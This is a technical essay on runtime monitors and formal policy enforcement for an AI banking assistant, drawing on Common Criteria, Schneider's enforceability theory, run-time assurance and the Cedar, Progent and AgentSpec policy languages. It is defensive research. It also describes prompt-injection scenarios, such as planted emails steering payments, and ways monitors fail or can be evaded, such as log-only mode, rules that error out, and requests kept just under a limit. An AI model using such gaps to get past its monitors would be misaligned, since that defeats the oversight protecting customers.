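Under the Common Criteria, the developer states the policy in a document called a security target, which may have to follow a template for that type of product. A laboratory checks the product against the target, and a national body certifies the result. At assurance levels EAL6 and EAL7, requirement ADV_SPM.1 says the developer must write a formal model of the security policy, prove that the modelled product cannot reach an insecure state, and show that the product's functional specification corresponds to the model.

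The developer of a monitor for the bank assistant could in principle give a proof of this kind. For example, R2 allows payments only to payees that an earlier lookup returned. The state would contain the set K of accounts returned so far and the list of completed transfers, and it would be secure if every transfer had gone to an account in K. The first state is secure because there are no transfers yet. The developer would then prove that every operation of the monitor leads from a secure state to a secure state.

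The current edition, CC:2022, has made the requirement harder to meet. The Joint Interpretation Library's *SPM interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), guidance for evaluators, explains that the formal model must normally cover all of a product's security functions, and warns that the effort can be high for complex products. *Formal methods* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out requirements for the changeover. The formal model should be easier to produce for a payment monitor than for an operating system, provided the bank keeps the monitor small.

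Schaefer complains that letting developers write their own policy can produce a huge number of slightly different policies, which even sophisticated customers will struggle to compare.

### Why so few products reached the top levels

The best cost records come from LOCK, a US government project that set out in 1987 to meet or exceed A1. It used about 211,000 hours of labour, excluding management and hardware. Smith (2001), who worked on the project, calculates in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* that the formal specifications and proofs added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. The formal work found 68% of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms.

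The team also used LOCK to build a guard, a product that passed email between classified and less classified networks. Only 14% of all the flaws found in that programme were of a type that formal methods could detect. This figure is compatible with the earlier percentage because it covers every flaw in the product, while the earlier one covers only security flaws in the core. Smith's talk *TCSEC* (2013) compares formal assurance to a dog trained to sniff out drugs, which finds what it looks for and nothing else. For the bank, a proof of R2 would rule out payments to unknown accounts, but it would not reveal that the monitor crashes when an invoice has no date.

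LOCK's figures come from one project that used the proof tools of around 1990, so they are a poor guide to what the work would cost now. Delay may be a more lasting problem than cost. Evaluators treated each interpretation of the criteria as a precedent, and Schaefer recalls that settling an interpretation took weeks, months or even years and tended to add new requirements. Some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete during the wait. By the time a product passed, customers were buying a version several maintenance releases newer. The mail guard went into service in military command centres but never completed its A1 evaluation. According to Smith, the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the National Security Agency did not want to repeat the exercise.

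Even ordinary evaluations were slow. Smith cites a 2006 US Government Accountability Office report in which evaluations at EAL4, a middle level, took nine to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000. Agent developers change their tools and harnesses much more often than that.

Customers did not ask for more, either. Lipner, who had worked at Digital Equipment, reports that the company cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. He also describes a naval experiment in which an access rule like the Orange Book's made a secure email system almost unusable. Designers could add exceptions for trusted programs, but these undermined the security model's guarantees. R3 forbids using text from an email to determine the payee, so the bank faces a similar problem when a customer wants to pay a new plumber's first invoice.

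Roger Schell, who also helped write the Orange Book, still defended the approach in 2013. He said on a panel with Smith that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and he and others cited a Multics system that had run for 20 years without one. Smith replies that he had used other Multics installations that did receive fixes over time, and that nobody had shown the unpatched one stayed secure. Schell also believed that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly, because he had seen quite different numbers on another project, but he had no records to support this. Smith's detailed records are the better evidence, though they cover only one project.

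Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and that when people began hunting for vulnerabilities in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better than others. That is evidence against the evaluation schemes, but weak evidence about proof, since hardly any of those products had reached the levels that require proof. Schaefer draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He thinks the commercial systems that won the market, with millions of lines of highly privileged code, are much easier to break into than the best of the evaluated ones.

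Agent developers could also adopt LOCK's use of a separate processor, which made every access decision and held the authoritative copy of the access rules so that malicious users had less chance of corrupting them. Smith reports that LOCK still ran at about 97% of the speed of the hardware vendor's ordinary Unix system.

### NIST's optional controls

The Orange Book's requirements survive in SP 800-53, the control catalogue that NIST is adapting for agents. Control AC-25 requires a reference monitor that meets Anderson's three conditions, for the access policies the organisation names. SA-17 covers how a developer documents a system's security design. Its first optional enhancement requires a formal policy model and a proof that the model is internally consistent and sufficient to enforce the chosen parts of the policy. Its third requires a formal specification and a demonstration, by proof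 as far as feasible, that the specification is consistent with the model. Together, these two enhancements are close to steps 1 to 3 of A1.

NIST also publishes baselines, the sets of controls that US federal agencies start from for systems of low, moderate and high impact. None includes AC-25. The high baseline includes SA-17 but neither of the two formal enhancements. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes the controls as "flexible and customizable", so an agency can choose to add AC-25 and the two enhancements.

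Another NIST document, *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), is about the policy itself. It observes that misconfigured access policies compromise systems more often than failures of cryptography do. Its main remedy is model checking. An administrator writes the access rules as a model with states and transitions, and separately specifies what must never happen. A program called a model checker then explores the model's possible states and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

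A requirement can also pass because it tests too little. Hu and colleagues therefore include mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately alters a rule and runs the check again. If the tool changes the bank's limit from 500 to 5,000 and every requirement still holds, then no requirement was testing the limit. They also describe how to generate test cases from the model, so that testers can check whether the running system behaves as the model does.

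Much of this applies directly to agents, because the bank's rules are an access policy. In 2025 NIST followed up with a guide to writing such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (2023) applied NIST's guidelines to the access rules of Google's cloud service. But the 2017 document is only guidance on methods, and no outside evaluator has to confirm that anyone followed it.

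### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Aircraft makers, much like the bank, want to use software, including machine-learned components, that is too complex for them to show in advance that it always behaves safely. The standards body ASTM addressed this problem in F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual design-time assurance.

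Take a drone that inspects roofs and must not cross the edge of a permitted area. A learned program steers it.

1. Before the flight, engineers define the safe states S (inside the area) and a simple backup, which brakes and then lands.
2. They work out the recoverable states R, a subset of S from which the backup can always keep the drone in S. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 30 metres to stop. Flying straight at the edge from 20 metres away, it is still inside the area but no longer recoverable.
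3. During the flight, the learned program proposes a command and the monitor predicts where it would take the drone before the next check.
4. If the drone would stay in R, a switch passes the command on.
5. If not, the switch disconnects the learned program and starts the backup.

Safety follows by induction. The drone starts in R, and each command that passes the check leaves it in R. When a command fails, the backup takes over from a state in R and keeps the drone in S. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned program chooses its commands.

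Run-time assurance depends on the sensors, the prediction, the switch and the backup, so these must be trustworthy. The scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* says that the run-time assurance components must meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment requires. The manufacturer does this work and, according to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), can use the results as evidence for the civil aviation authority. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends that developers ideally use formal methods to verify the architecture around a learned component.

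It is unclear how widely manufacturers use F3269. Ancel (2022) describes research on small drones that applies run-time assurance and cites the standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasoning for its second revision. These publications indicate serious interest in the standard but are not evidence of routine use in certified aircraft.

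DO-333, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, allows developers of airborne software to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, such as proof, but does not require them to. It supplements DO-178C, the main guidance for certifying that software. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, the developer must justify every assumption, and the method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must still do some testing on the real hardware. These conditions would suit a bank that wanted to prove its monitor's code correct.

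### When refusing is not safe

In the bank assistant, the language model takes the place of the learned program, and a monitor in front of send_money can act as both monitor and switch. Stopping a tool call is easier than stopping a drone in one respect, because it needs no braking distance. The monitor can allow transfers right up to the limit of 500 and still block a transfer of 501.

The backup is harder to supply. Refusing a single transfer usually works, because the money stays where it is. But suppose the bank gives the assistant tools for standing orders and extends R2 to them, and a customer asks it to move the rent to a new landlord. The assistant cancels the old order, which the policy allows, and then tries to set up the new one. The monitor blocks it because no lookup has returned the new landlord's account, so nobody receives the rent. The equivalent of staying in R would be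 to allow the cancellation only if the new order would also pass, but to check that, the monitor would need the assistant's next action in advance.

The bank could instead design a backup that restores the old order, but it would have to test that backup as carefully as the monitor itself. Another option is a backup that holds the call and asks the customer, which works only if the customer answers in time. Refusing some actions is more dangerous than allowing them. If the assistant is trying to freeze a stolen card, every minute of delay may cost money, so the bank would probably want to let that call through by default.

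Aircraft engineers can also list the quantities that matter, such as position, speed and height, and calculate how fast each can change. No similar list exists for office work. R1 to R3 cover payments, but if the assistant can also send mail, it could forward the customer's transaction history to a stranger without breaking any of them.

Hazards such as wind do not adapt to a safety monitor, but an attacker who knows R1 may well ask for 499 to get around it. The Orange Book assumed that a hostile program was running inside the system, which is the safer assumption for an agent that reads other people's emails.

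## Which rules can a runtime check enforce in principle?

Even a perfectly built monitor cannot enforce every rule, because some rules depend on what happens later and others on what would have happened in a session that never took place. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory for ordinary programs, long before language model agents existed. It also applies to agents because it depends only on the sequence of actions, not on what produces them.

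### Safety and liveness

In this theory, an action is anything that appears in the trace, such as a tool call, its result or a message from the user. A trace may be finite or infinite, since some systems are meant to run indefinitely. A property is the set of traces that comply with some rule, and whether a trace complies depends on that trace alone.

A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning, called a prefix, that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, for every σ ∉ P there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that σ′·τ ∉ P for every τ. R1 is a safety property because once the assistant has sent 600 without confirmation, nothing it does later makes the session compliant. Even if the bank gets the money back, the trace still contains the forbidden transfer. R2 is a safety property for the same reason.

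P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation in P. An example is "the assistant eventually answers every customer". However long a customer has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite trace shows a violation. Adding a deadline, as in "the assistant answers every customer within ten minutes", makes the rule a safety property, because a violation then happens at an identifiable moment.

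Many rules mix safety and liveness requirements. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites an earlier proof that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. If the bank requires that every transfer go to a known payee and that the customer eventually get a receipt, it can separate the two requirements and use a monitor to enforce the first.

### Monitors that can only stop a run

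In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it checks each step a program is about to take and can only end the run. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor has only one trace to go on, so the rule has to judge each trace by itself.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the trace would break the rule with the next action added, the monitor must stop the run there, even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might end before it takes that action.
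3. A monitor that rejects a trace has to do so after a finite number of steps.

Suppose the bank requires an audit log entry for every transfer, and the assistant writes the entry after calling send_money. If the monitor allows the call, the session may crash before the assistant writes the entry. If the monitor blocks the call, the assistant can never make a transfer, even one it would have logged. The bank can avoid the problem by requiring the entry before the transfer. That rule is a safety property and serves nearly the same purpose.

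A monitor that blocked everything would enforce R1, R2 and R3 perfectly. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) excludes such monitors by requiring a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through complies with the rule, and transparent if it leaves compliant sessions unchanged.

Giving up some transparency can be worthwhile. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it, although it will block some sessions that the weaker rule allows. For instance, taking send_money away from the assistant would enforce R2 but prevent every payment. He also shows that monitors can be combined, so the bank can enforce both R1 and R2 by running a monitor for each.

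### An automaton for R2

Schneider describes the monitors in this class as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and transitions that specify the next state for an action taken in the current state. If the current state has no transition for an action, the monitor blocks it.

R2 allows payments only to accounts that an earlier lookup returned. For a single account p, such as the plumber's, the automaton needs two states and starts in "unknown".

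| Current state | A lookup returns p | send_money to p | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | go to known | no transition, so block | stay in unknown |
| known | stay in known | stay in known | stay in known |

In an allowed session, the assistant reads the inbox, calls get_transactions, which returns p, and then pays 180 to p. The automaton stays in "unknown" after the inbox is read and moves to "known" after the lookup, where it has a transition for the payment. In a forbidden session, the assistant reads the inbox and immediately tries to pay p. The automaton is still in "unknown", where it has no transition for this call, so the monitor blocks the payment. R2 requires the lookup even though p is the plumber's account.

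Schneider's monitors would end the session at that point. He adds that a monitor could instead reject the step and let the program try another, without changing which rules monitors can enforce. Rejecting the step is usually the better design for an agent. The model receives the refusal as text, looks up the account and tries again, this time complying with R2.

To cover all accounts, the bank can replace the two states with the set K from the Common Criteria example, which holds the accounts returned so far. The monitor allows send_money(x) only if x is in K. In principle K can grow without limit, which no real memory can hold, but Schneider expects practical policies to need only modest storage. (Temporal logics, which come later, let people write such rules without listing states.)

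### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues proved that Schneider's limit does not apply to all monitors, contrary to common belief. They studied edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf.

An edit automaton can enforce the audit rule in its original form. It holds back the transfer until the assistant writes the log entry, then releases both. If the session ends first, the transfer never happens. The monitor could also write the entry itself.

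More generally, Ligatti and colleagues show how to build an edit automaton for any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An endless session satisfies such a property if and only if it keeps returning to a point where everything so far is in order. The audit rule is an infinite renewal property because the session is in order whenever every transfer has its entry. Infinite renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

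These powers are harder to use with an agent than the theory suggests. Suppose send_money returns a reference number and the log entry has to contain it. The monitor won't release the transfer until the entry is written, but the assistant can't write the entry until the transfer returns the number. The monitor can also insert an action only if it can work out what to insert. It can fill in a log entry from the details of a transfer, but it cannot write a helpful answer to a customer. A monitor could enforce "eventually answer every customer" by sending each of them a form letter, which would satisfy the rule without helping the customers.

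### Events that a monitor cannot stop

A rule can be a safety property and still be unenforceable. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. A wait that exceeds the limit violates the rule, and a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact condition for when a monitor can enforce a rule. It divides actions into those the monitor controls and those it can only observe. One of its rules forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can enforce this rule by refusing the login, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. The monitor cannot enforce this one because the violation occurs at a tick of the clock, which it can only observe.

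They prove that a monitor that can only stop the run exists for a rule if and only if three conditions hold:

- Every violating trace has a prefix that is already beyond repair and whose last action is one the monitor controls.
- A program can always determine whether a finite trace is the beginning of some compliant trace.
- The empty trace complies.

The bank's monitor controls tool calls, but it can only observe the clock, the user's messages and other people's dealings with the account. It can refuse a read_inbox call, but it cannot remove an email's text once that text is in the model's input. It therefore cannot enforce "the model never reads a planted instruction" without blocking the inbox altogether. It can enforce "after the model reads an email from an unknown sender, every transfer needs confirmation". Like the login rule, this rule restricts an action the monitor controls after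 an event it cannot prevent.

The monitor also cannot enforce the rule that the customer's account must never be overdrawn, because a direct debit may overdraw it without any action by the assistant. It can enforce a rule against transfers that leave less than 200 in the account, which makes an overdraft less likely but does not rule it out.

A program can determine whether a policy is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor, provided the bank writes the policy as a finite-state automaton or in a standard temporal logic. Basin and colleagues show that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. The problem is harder when the logic includes time limits. But the bank would run this analysis when it changes the policy, not at every call.

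No program can correctly decide, for every policy that needs an unlimited stack as memory, whether a monitor can enforce it. One such policy, which a bank might want for standing orders, requires the agent to undo its earlier steps in reverse order after a failure. A monitor can enforce this particular policy if it can stop every action.

### Rules that compare sessions

Some rules concern all the sessions a system could produce, so no single trace can show whether the system complies. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a hyperproperty, formally a set of sets of traces. Their example is a limit on mean response time. If the mean over all sessions must be below one second, the rule is a hyperproperty, because a slow session may be acceptable if the others are fast. The rule would be a property of single traces if the limit applied to the mean in each session.

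Noninterference is the most important hyperproperty for security. It requires that commands from high-clearance users not affect what low-clearance users observe. Checking a trace requires comparing it with another trace in which the high-clearance commands are missing but low-clearance users observe the same events.

R3, which forbids text from an email to determine the payee, is the same kind of rule if taken literally. Consider two sessions that are identical except for the text of the emails. R3 then requires

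payee(t) = payee(t′) for all traces t and t′ that differ only in email text and its effects.

One session cannot settle this, because its trace does not show whether an email or a lookup determined the payee. The bank could rerun the session without the email and compare the payees, but that tests only one alternative, and the rule covers every possible email. A language model may also give different outputs on the same input.

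The practical solution is to enforce a stricter safety property. Schneider notes that monitors described as preventing information flow do this. His example of a security automaton prohibits a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The bank's equivalent would prohibit send_money after read_inbox. This prevents emails from determining the payee, but it also prevents the assistant from paying the plumber's invoice. Data labels, covered later, allow stricter rules that block fewer honest payments.

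Blocking can even cause violations of a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the runs in which the system chose 0 or 1 leaves only runs that reveal the secret. By contrast, removing runs never causes a violation of a safety property. In the bank's case, a monitor that refuses to send a reply only when the customer's account is overdrawn would reveal the overdraft to anyone who notices the refusal.

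### Policies as functions of the path

A recent framework applies similar ideas directly to agents. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function

π(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ is the path so far (essentially the trace), s* is the proposed next action, and Σ is a record that the organisation keeps across all its agents. The function returns the probability that the action violates the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

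R1 depends on s*, and R2 depends on both s* and Pᵢ. A daily limit on transfers would also need Σ, because two sessions that each send 300 may look harmless separately. But Σ records only what has happened, so it does not provide the comparison that R3 requires if read literally.

Kaptein and colleagues present static access control as a special case in which the function ignores the path, the action's arguments and the shared record. The function returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's permission list and 1 otherwise. The claim is correct, though it would hold for almost any rule, since a function can always ignore some of its inputs. It does make clear that a permission list cannot express R2, because such a list gives the same answer before and after the lookup.

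They go too far in saying that only a runtime check can enforce a policy that depends on earlier steps. Removing send_money, for instance, enforces R2 without any check of the path. Their abstract also counts prompts among the special cases, but the body of the paper calls prompting "not a case at all". The latter description is correct, because a prompt makes some actions less likely but does not evaluate any of them.

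If the function returns only 0 or 1, it does the same job as Schneider's automata and has the same limits. The framework's main additions are the shared record and the intermediate scores. It combines several policies into one score, v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), which is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same suspicious payee, the combined score is 0.75, although the true probability may still be 0.5.

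Kaptein and colleagues present their framework as conceptual and report no experiments. Its measure of overall risk uses only the score at the last step of each task. One sample policy gives a positive score when an agent is about to send sensitive data outside the organisation, and 0 for any other action. Under that policy, a task that leaked data halfway through and ended with a harmless step would add nothing to the measured risk. For payments, the bank would do better with rules that return only yes or no.

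### Whether a right can ever leak

A bank may also want to know in advance whether its permission system could ever give an agent a right it should not have. In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Langweg, in *Information Security and Security Architecture*, lists the model's six basic operations, which enter or delete a right, create or delete a subject, and create or delete an object. The system's rules combine these operations into commands, such as "the owner of a file may give anybody the right to read it". Harrison and colleagues call a system safe if a given subject can never acquire a particular right. This meaning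 of "safe" differs from the one in "safety property".

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005), a lecture, sets out the proof. The proof constructs a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The table stores the machine's memory, and the commands carry out its steps. The right leaks if and only if the machine reaches a certain state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore also predict whether any given program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible.

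This limit does not affect the monitor, which decides about one call from one finite trace. It could affect a bank that lets its assistant start helper agents and pass rights to them under complicated rules. Even then, the theorem excludes only a method that works for all systems, and the question may be easy to answer for a particular bank.

Restricted policy languages avoid the problem by giving up some of the model's power. If nobody can create subjects or objects, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents, so a program can in principle examine them all. Harrison and colleagues identified decidable cases, including systems in which each command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof of how hard that case is to decide in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

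O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes another system from 1976, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, for which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. If the bank's rules ensure that every handover gives a helper only rights the assistant already has, the answer is immediate, because no helper can obtain a right that the assistant lacked.

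### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". If the result applied to monitors, no policy could hold against prompt injection. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), the paper containing the proof, counts policy engines and approval workflows as guardrails, but its main theorems are about programs that verify statements about prompts.

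Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many short programs, so the statement is true for some forbidden x.
2. Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for every n. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the prompt in question.
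3. This program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a part of fixed length. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits.
4. The program therefore outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never verify the statement.

The unprovable fact is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A filter doesn't need that length. It only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, and the proof does not show that this is impossible. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore does not follow, since a filter that blocks every prompt would stop them all, even though it would be useless. Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. For such a system, a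 complete list of forbidden prompts would be finite and would catch them all, though nobody could compile or store it.

A better reason to distrust prompt filters is that attackers can exploit the ambiguity of language, for instance by hiding a request in a poem or a role-play. Vassilev describes these attacks and cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

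None of this affects a monitor that enforces R1, because the monitor compares the amount with 500 and no wording in an email can change the result. NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A monitor on send_money limits the damage by restricting which payments a deceived assistant can make.

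## How is a single action checked, and how can a set of permissions be proved consistent?

A monitor can enforce R1, the rule about transfers above 500, by checking only the amount in the pending call and whether the user has confirmed. Developers have built several rule languages for such checks. For some of these languages, a program can also prove before deployment that a set of rules never allows what the bank wants to exclude.

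### The path of one call

Suppose the model writes a send_money call with a payee's account number and an amount of 600. The check has five steps:

1. The harness, or a gateway behind it, receives the call and holds it.
2. It converts the call into facts with fixed types. The tool is send_money, the payee is a string and the amount is the integer 600.
3. It adds facts that the model did not supply, such as who the customer is and whether the customer has confirmed this transfer.
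4. A policy engine evaluates the rules on these facts.
5. If the verdict is "allow", the call goes on to the bank's server. Otherwise the model receives a refusal as text and can try something else.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. It opened the feature to all customers in thirteen regions in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

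The reliability of a check depends on where its facts come from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes values in the caller's login token, which the model cannot alter, from values in the tool call, which the model writes. R1 can safely use the amount the model writes, because the bank will transfer that amount if the call goes through, but it cannot safely use an argument named "confirmed", because a deceived model could set it to true.

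This makes R1 awkward to enforce in AgentCore. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule there can read only the caller's identity, the token's claims and the tool's arguments. The bank would have to issue a new token after each confirmation, or limit the assistant to transfers of up to 500 and have customers make larger ones in the bank's ordinary app.

AgentCore's policy engine can either block forbidden calls or only log its decisions. AWS recommends the log-only mode for testing. If a bank forgot to switch modes after testing, the engine would still check each call but wouldn't block the forbidden ones.

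### R1 in three languages

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. R1 would look like this:

```
rule @confirm_large_transfer
trigger send_money
check
    amount_above_500
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The condition, amount_above_500, names a short Python function that somebody has to write. If all conditions hold, AgentSpec carries out the response, which here is to pause and let the user decide. AgentSpec can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. It connects to LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, at three points: before an action (the point R1 uses), after the action's result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

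Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules over tool names and arguments. In their notation R1 takes two rules:

```
forbid send_money when { not (amount <= 500) }, fallback request user inspection
allow  send_money when { amount <= 500 }, fallback return "Not allowed"
```

For each call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold, and blocks the call if there is none. A transfer of 600 matches the forbid rule, so Progent refers it to the user, as that rule's fallback specifies.

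AgentCore uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for access rules in ordinary software. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a request as a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any other facts the application supplies. A harness that uses Cedar directly, without AgentCore's restrictions, can put the confirmation in the context:

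```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 || context.confirmed };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, regardless of the order of the rules. Unlike the other two languages, Cedar can only allow or deny, so the harness has to ask the customer and then resubmit the request.

The three languages treat unforeseen actions differently. If the bank adds a schedule_payment tool and forgets to write a rule for it, AgentSpec allows calls to the tool because no rule has that trigger, while Progent and Cedar block them. Blocking is the better default for a bank, since customers will soon complain about a payment that fails but may not notice one that should have been blocked.

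However, Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Suppose the bank permits all transfers and adds a rule forbidding those above 500 that are not confirmed. If the harness omits the "confirmed" fact from a request for 600, the forbid rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows the transfer. With the version of R1 above, the same omission makes Cedar ignore the permit rule and deny the request. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by comparing the rules with a description of the expected facts, provided the harness supplies those facts.

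### What tests of the rules found

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. They gave the code agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw being tested for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, but only 3 of 25 in the side-channel flaw category. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

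AgentSpec prevented every hazardous robot task, while the robot's completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the law in all eight driving scenarios. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. The tests therefore show that people can express such rules in AgentSpec, but are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has described. None of the tests involved prompt injection.

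AWS's account of AgentCore contains worked examples but no test results. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested Cedar on recorded sessions of agents that work with medical records. A language model had translated the rules from a written policy. In one set of 300 sessions with ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 89, and Cedar would have blocked all 89.

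This isn't necessarily a success, because the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and obtain confirmation before any change, so they may well have blocked a lot of legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules covered, but not whether agents could still do their jobs. They also state that Cedar's block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate measured with an earlier, hand-written set of rules, but in the set of 300 it was lower (30.3% against 39.0%).

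### Asking a solver about the rules

Testing a policy on recorded calls shows only how it handles those calls. An SMT solver can check the policy for all possible calls at once. It is a program that decides whether any values, such as numbers or strings, make a logical formula true.

Suppose the bank wants to spare customers some confirmations and adds an exception for trusted payees. It now has two Cedar rules:

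```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { context.amount > 0 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 && !context.confirmed && !context.trusted };
```

Let a be the amount, c whether the customer has confirmed, and t whether the payee is trusted. In logical notation, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The rules become:

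- Permit: P = (a > 0)
- Forbid: F = (a > 500) ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬t
- Allowed by the policy: P ∧ ¬F
- Excluded by R1: B = (a > 500) ∧ ¬c

The bank wants to know whether the policy allows anything that R1 excludes, so it gives the solver the formula

P ∧ ¬F ∧ B.

The solver returns "satisfiable" and values that make the formula true, for instance a = 501, c = false and t = true. These values describe a counterexample, an unconfirmed transfer of 501 to a trusted payee. This is easy to confirm by hand, because B requires a to be above 500 and c to be false, and under those conditions F fails only if t is true.

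The bank now has to decide whether R1 or the policy is wrong. If it wants the exception, it should change R1 and check the policy against the new version. If it wants to keep R1, it removes "&& !context.trusted" from the forbid rule, which makes F the same as B. The formula becomes P ∧ ¬B ∧ B. No values can make B both true and false, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

This proves that no request, whatever its amount and payee, is both allowed by the two rules and excluded by R1 as written in the formula. No number of test transfers could establish that. But the proof leaves several things open:

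- The policy may be useless. A policy that forbids every transfer also gives "unsatisfiable". The bank should therefore ask a second question, whether the policy allows a confirmed transfer of 600, and here it wants the answer "satisfiable".
- The facts may be wrong. If the harness records a confirmation when the customer said yes to a different payment, the monitor will allow a transfer that the customer never approved.
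- The formula may not express what the bank meant. If send_money counts in pence, the limit is 5 pounds. Two transfers of 300 each also comply, because the formula is about one request at a time.
- The call may take another route to the bank's server, or the policy engine may contain a bug. (Cedar's developers have machine-checked proofs about the engine's design, which come later.)

With two rules, a careful reader would find the mistake without a solver. Larger policies are harder to check, partly because exceptions are easy to misread. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that applies unless an order contains limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. AWS's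 analysis tool compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

The tool also finds rules that can never apply, such as one requiring a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier, as well as permit rules that a forbid rule cancels completely. AgentCore runs such checks when a developer attaches rules to a gateway, and rejects the change if it finds an error.

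Cedar's designers left loops and some other features out of the language to make this analysis possible. Cutler and colleagues built a compiler that translates rules into formulas. The compiler is sound, so if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists. It is also complete, so every counterexample is a request that could really occur. The formulas are decidable, which means the solver can always reach an answer in principle.

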